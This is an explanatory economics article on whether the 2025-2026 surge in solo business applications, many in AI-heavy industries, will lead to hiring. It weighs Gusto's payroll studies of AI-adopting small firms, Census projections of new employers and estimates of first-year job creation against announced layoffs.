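Nasdaq is hopeful because of the industries these founders choose. Axios reported that nearly half the growth in solo applications came from industries that use AI heavily, such as technology, finance and professional services. Productivity in those industries has grown by 2.2% a year since 2005, compared with 1.6% in industries with medium AI use, and has fallen slightly where AI use is low. But much of the past productivity growth probably came from large companies spreading the cost of software and research over millions of customers, an advantage that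 a solo consultant filing under the same industry code doesn't have.

Duprey argues that software companies gain more from the rise than workers do, because a business that never hires still pays for its website, accounts and AI tools every month. Normyle puts the price of a premium AI subscription at $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, which is 3.5% of the $68,300 average pay per payroll job. If the subscription replaces an employee, the software company receives only a small part of the wages saved, and the owner keeps the rest or passes it on to customers through lower prices. No wages were lost if the owner could never have afforded an employee.

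Duprey also cites US payroll growth, from 158.4 million jobs in October 2025 to 159.3 million a year later, which he calls modest beside half a million applications a month. This is weak evidence about new businesses because payroll figures leave out most self-employed people, and hiring or layoffs at large employers can easily outweigh changes at companies a few months old.

### Small firms that hired after adopting AI

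Optimists expect small firms to use AI to win business they once had to leave to larger competitors, and then to hire. Flight argued that AI would help small companies expand more easily. Holly Wade of the National Federation of Independent Business, a lobbying group, told Axios that large businesses "start off small" and rarely appear out of nowhere.

The most direct evidence is *Small Businesses that Adopted AI Are Hiring Faster*, which the payroll company Gusto published in September 2026. Gusto used payroll records to count employees each quarter at 1,593 small businesses that said in an April 2025 survey that they used generative AI, and at 669 that knew about it but hadn't adopted it.

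Owners began using AI at different times, so Gusto compared each adopter with businesses that had not adopted it yet or never did, measuring the change in staff numbers from the quarter before adoption. If an adopter grew from 10 employees to 11 over the following year while similar businesses stayed at 10, the estimated effect would be 10%. Staff numbers in the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption.

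Adopters' headcount was about 4.5% higher than that of comparable businesses soon after adoption and 6.8% higher by the end of the fourth quarter. Among businesses with fewer than 10 employees the gap was about 10%, and among very small community services businesses, such as dental practices and clinics, it was 19%. Businesses with 10 to 24 employees showed no measurable change. The new staff, who included therapists, dental hygienists, teachers, technicians and cooks, mostly did work that customers pay for.

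Gusto measured headcount, but it summarises the result as adopters "hiring 7% more". Headcount also rises when fewer people leave, so adopters might have kept staff longer without hiring more people.

Gusto acknowledges that its findings don't prove AI caused the growth. Owners choose when to adopt AI, and they may do so because they already expect to expand. A dentist might rent a second treatment room, then buy an AI tool for the paperwork and hire a hygienist. AI would appear to have caused the growth, even though the expansion led to both decisions. Similar growth before adoption can't rule this out, because the dentist may have signed the lease in the same month the practice adopted AI.

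Businesses that used AI only for everyday tasks grew as much as those that had built it deep into their operations. If AI were causing the growth, one might expect heavier users to grow more. A few simple tasks may provide most of the benefit, but it could also be that energetic owners both try new tools and hire more people.

The April 2025 survey also couldn't include businesses that had adopted AI and since closed, such as those that expanded too fast. Owners gave only the year they first used AI, so the quarter of adoption is uncertain. Gusto itself gains when small businesses hire.

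The study's biggest limitation as evidence for the October claim is that every business in it already had a payroll. The owner of a six-person clinic who saves five hours a week on paperwork may have patients waiting and know whom to hire. A laid-off marketing manager working alone has to find enough customers to pay a first employee, register as an employer, and learn to manage someone. Gusto's results provide little evidence about how often AI helps a founder make that first hire.

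### New firms with smaller teams

By contrast, Gusto had reported in April that information and professional services businesses founded in 2024 had about 6% fewer employees after 12 months than those founded in 2023. The gap was 16% in the San Francisco Bay Area and around 10% in other large technology hubs, with no meaningful change elsewhere. Gusto found no significant difference in other industries.

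The two results can both be true. An established clinic may use AI to serve more patients and need more hygienists, while a new software company may use it instead of hiring a second programmer. The founders leaving technology and office jobs are more likely to start businesses like the software company.

A fall in average size doesn't necessarily mean that any founder hired fewer people. Suppose ten new firms have five employees each, and AI then allows two more firms to open with one employee each. The average falls from 5 to 4.3, but total employment rises from 50 to 52. Gusto similarly argues that more new firms could make up for smaller teams.

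The number of new employers would have to rise by about 6.4% to offset a 6% fall in their average size. Gusto supports its case with the rise in total applications, but most of those applicants don't plan to hire. In the information sector, applications with planned wages fell from 731 in August 2025 to 605 in December, according to the Census Bureau. The increase in solo applicants can't fill that gap unless many of them later hire.

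Gusto's other figures give less reason for optimism about the smallest firms. TechIntelPro reported that businesses with one to four employees added an average of 700 jobs a month in the year to March 2026, while those with 20 to 49 added 22,600. These figures are consistent with the finding about AI adopters, since job losses at other businesses could offset the adopters' gains.

These firms may hire different people from those who lost jobs. Small-business employment grew 9.6% between January 2023 and November 2025, but only 3.4% in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as copywriting and accounting, according to Accounting Today's *AI connected to slightly more hiring, but growth favors older workers*. Employment of workers aged 22 to 28 in those occupations fell.

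### New workplaces and first-year jobs

The Richmond Fed reported that applications and new workplaces have historically been closely linked, which gives more reason for optimism. O'Trakoun also found that applications had grown most in industries with strong job growth between 1990 and 2019, and thought this mix of industries could help future hiring.

The link may be weaker now because a workplace enters those figures only when it has employees. During the pandemic, total applications and applications from likely employers rose together, so either could have predicted new workplaces. But between the first quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, total applications rose 29%, while high-propensity applications rose 9% and planned-wages applications fell. O'Trakoun's workplace data stop too early to show which of these measures new workplaces will follow.

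An industry's past job growth also may not predict how many people its newest firms will hire. Professional services added jobs for decades because law firms, accountants and consultancies hired staff. If the new applicants in that industry use AI to avoid building such firms, its past growth is little help in estimating how many people they will employ.

The Kauffman Foundation's measure of early job creation counts the jobs that new employers create in their first year. Fairlie put it at 5.3 jobs per 1,000 people in 2025, above the level before the pandemic. That was the same as in 2024, while the monthly rate at which adults became new business owners rose from 0.33% to 0.36%. The underlying job records probably cover years that end in March. If so, the 2025 figure misses most of the recent rise in applications.

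### Jobs from one month of applications

Fairlie's figure of 5.3 jobs per 1,000 people also allows a rough estimate of how many jobs October's applicants might create. In a population of about 340 million, that rate is about 1.8 million jobs a year. The Census projections imply about 350,000 new employers a year if a business has four quarters to hire, or 490,000 if it has eight. That works out to between 3.7 and 5.2 jobs per employer, though the two sources define a new employer slightly differently.

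At that size, October's 27,867 projected employers would create between 103,000 and 145,000 jobs. Employers announced 43,994 job cuts in October and attributed 1,265 of them to AI. Even in May, when AI-attributed cuts were highest, announced cuts totaled 97,006. New employers therefore seem to create more jobs than large companies announce they will cut.

This comparison overstates how much the new businesses' hiring offsets layoffs. Announced cuts are a small part of all layoffs, which total about 1.7 million a month. The new jobs would also appear gradually over a year, and some would soon disappear, since about 22% of new workplaces close within 12 months. Others would replace jobs at existing firms that lost customers to the new ones. If the new firms are 6% smaller than earlier ones, the estimate falls by another 6,000 to 9,000 jobs.

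New employers were already creating jobs on this scale before the recent rise in applications. WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station, reported 473,679 applications in August 2025 and about 28,725 new businesses projected to hire within a year. In August 2026, applications were 12% higher, at about 532,300, but the number of projected employers had not risen, at about 28,600.

On those projections, the roughly 58,600 extra applications in August 2026 would create no jobs beyond any work the owners found for themselves. The model may underestimate hiring by founders who use AI, but even if one in 20 of those applicants hired one person, that would add only about 2,900 jobs.
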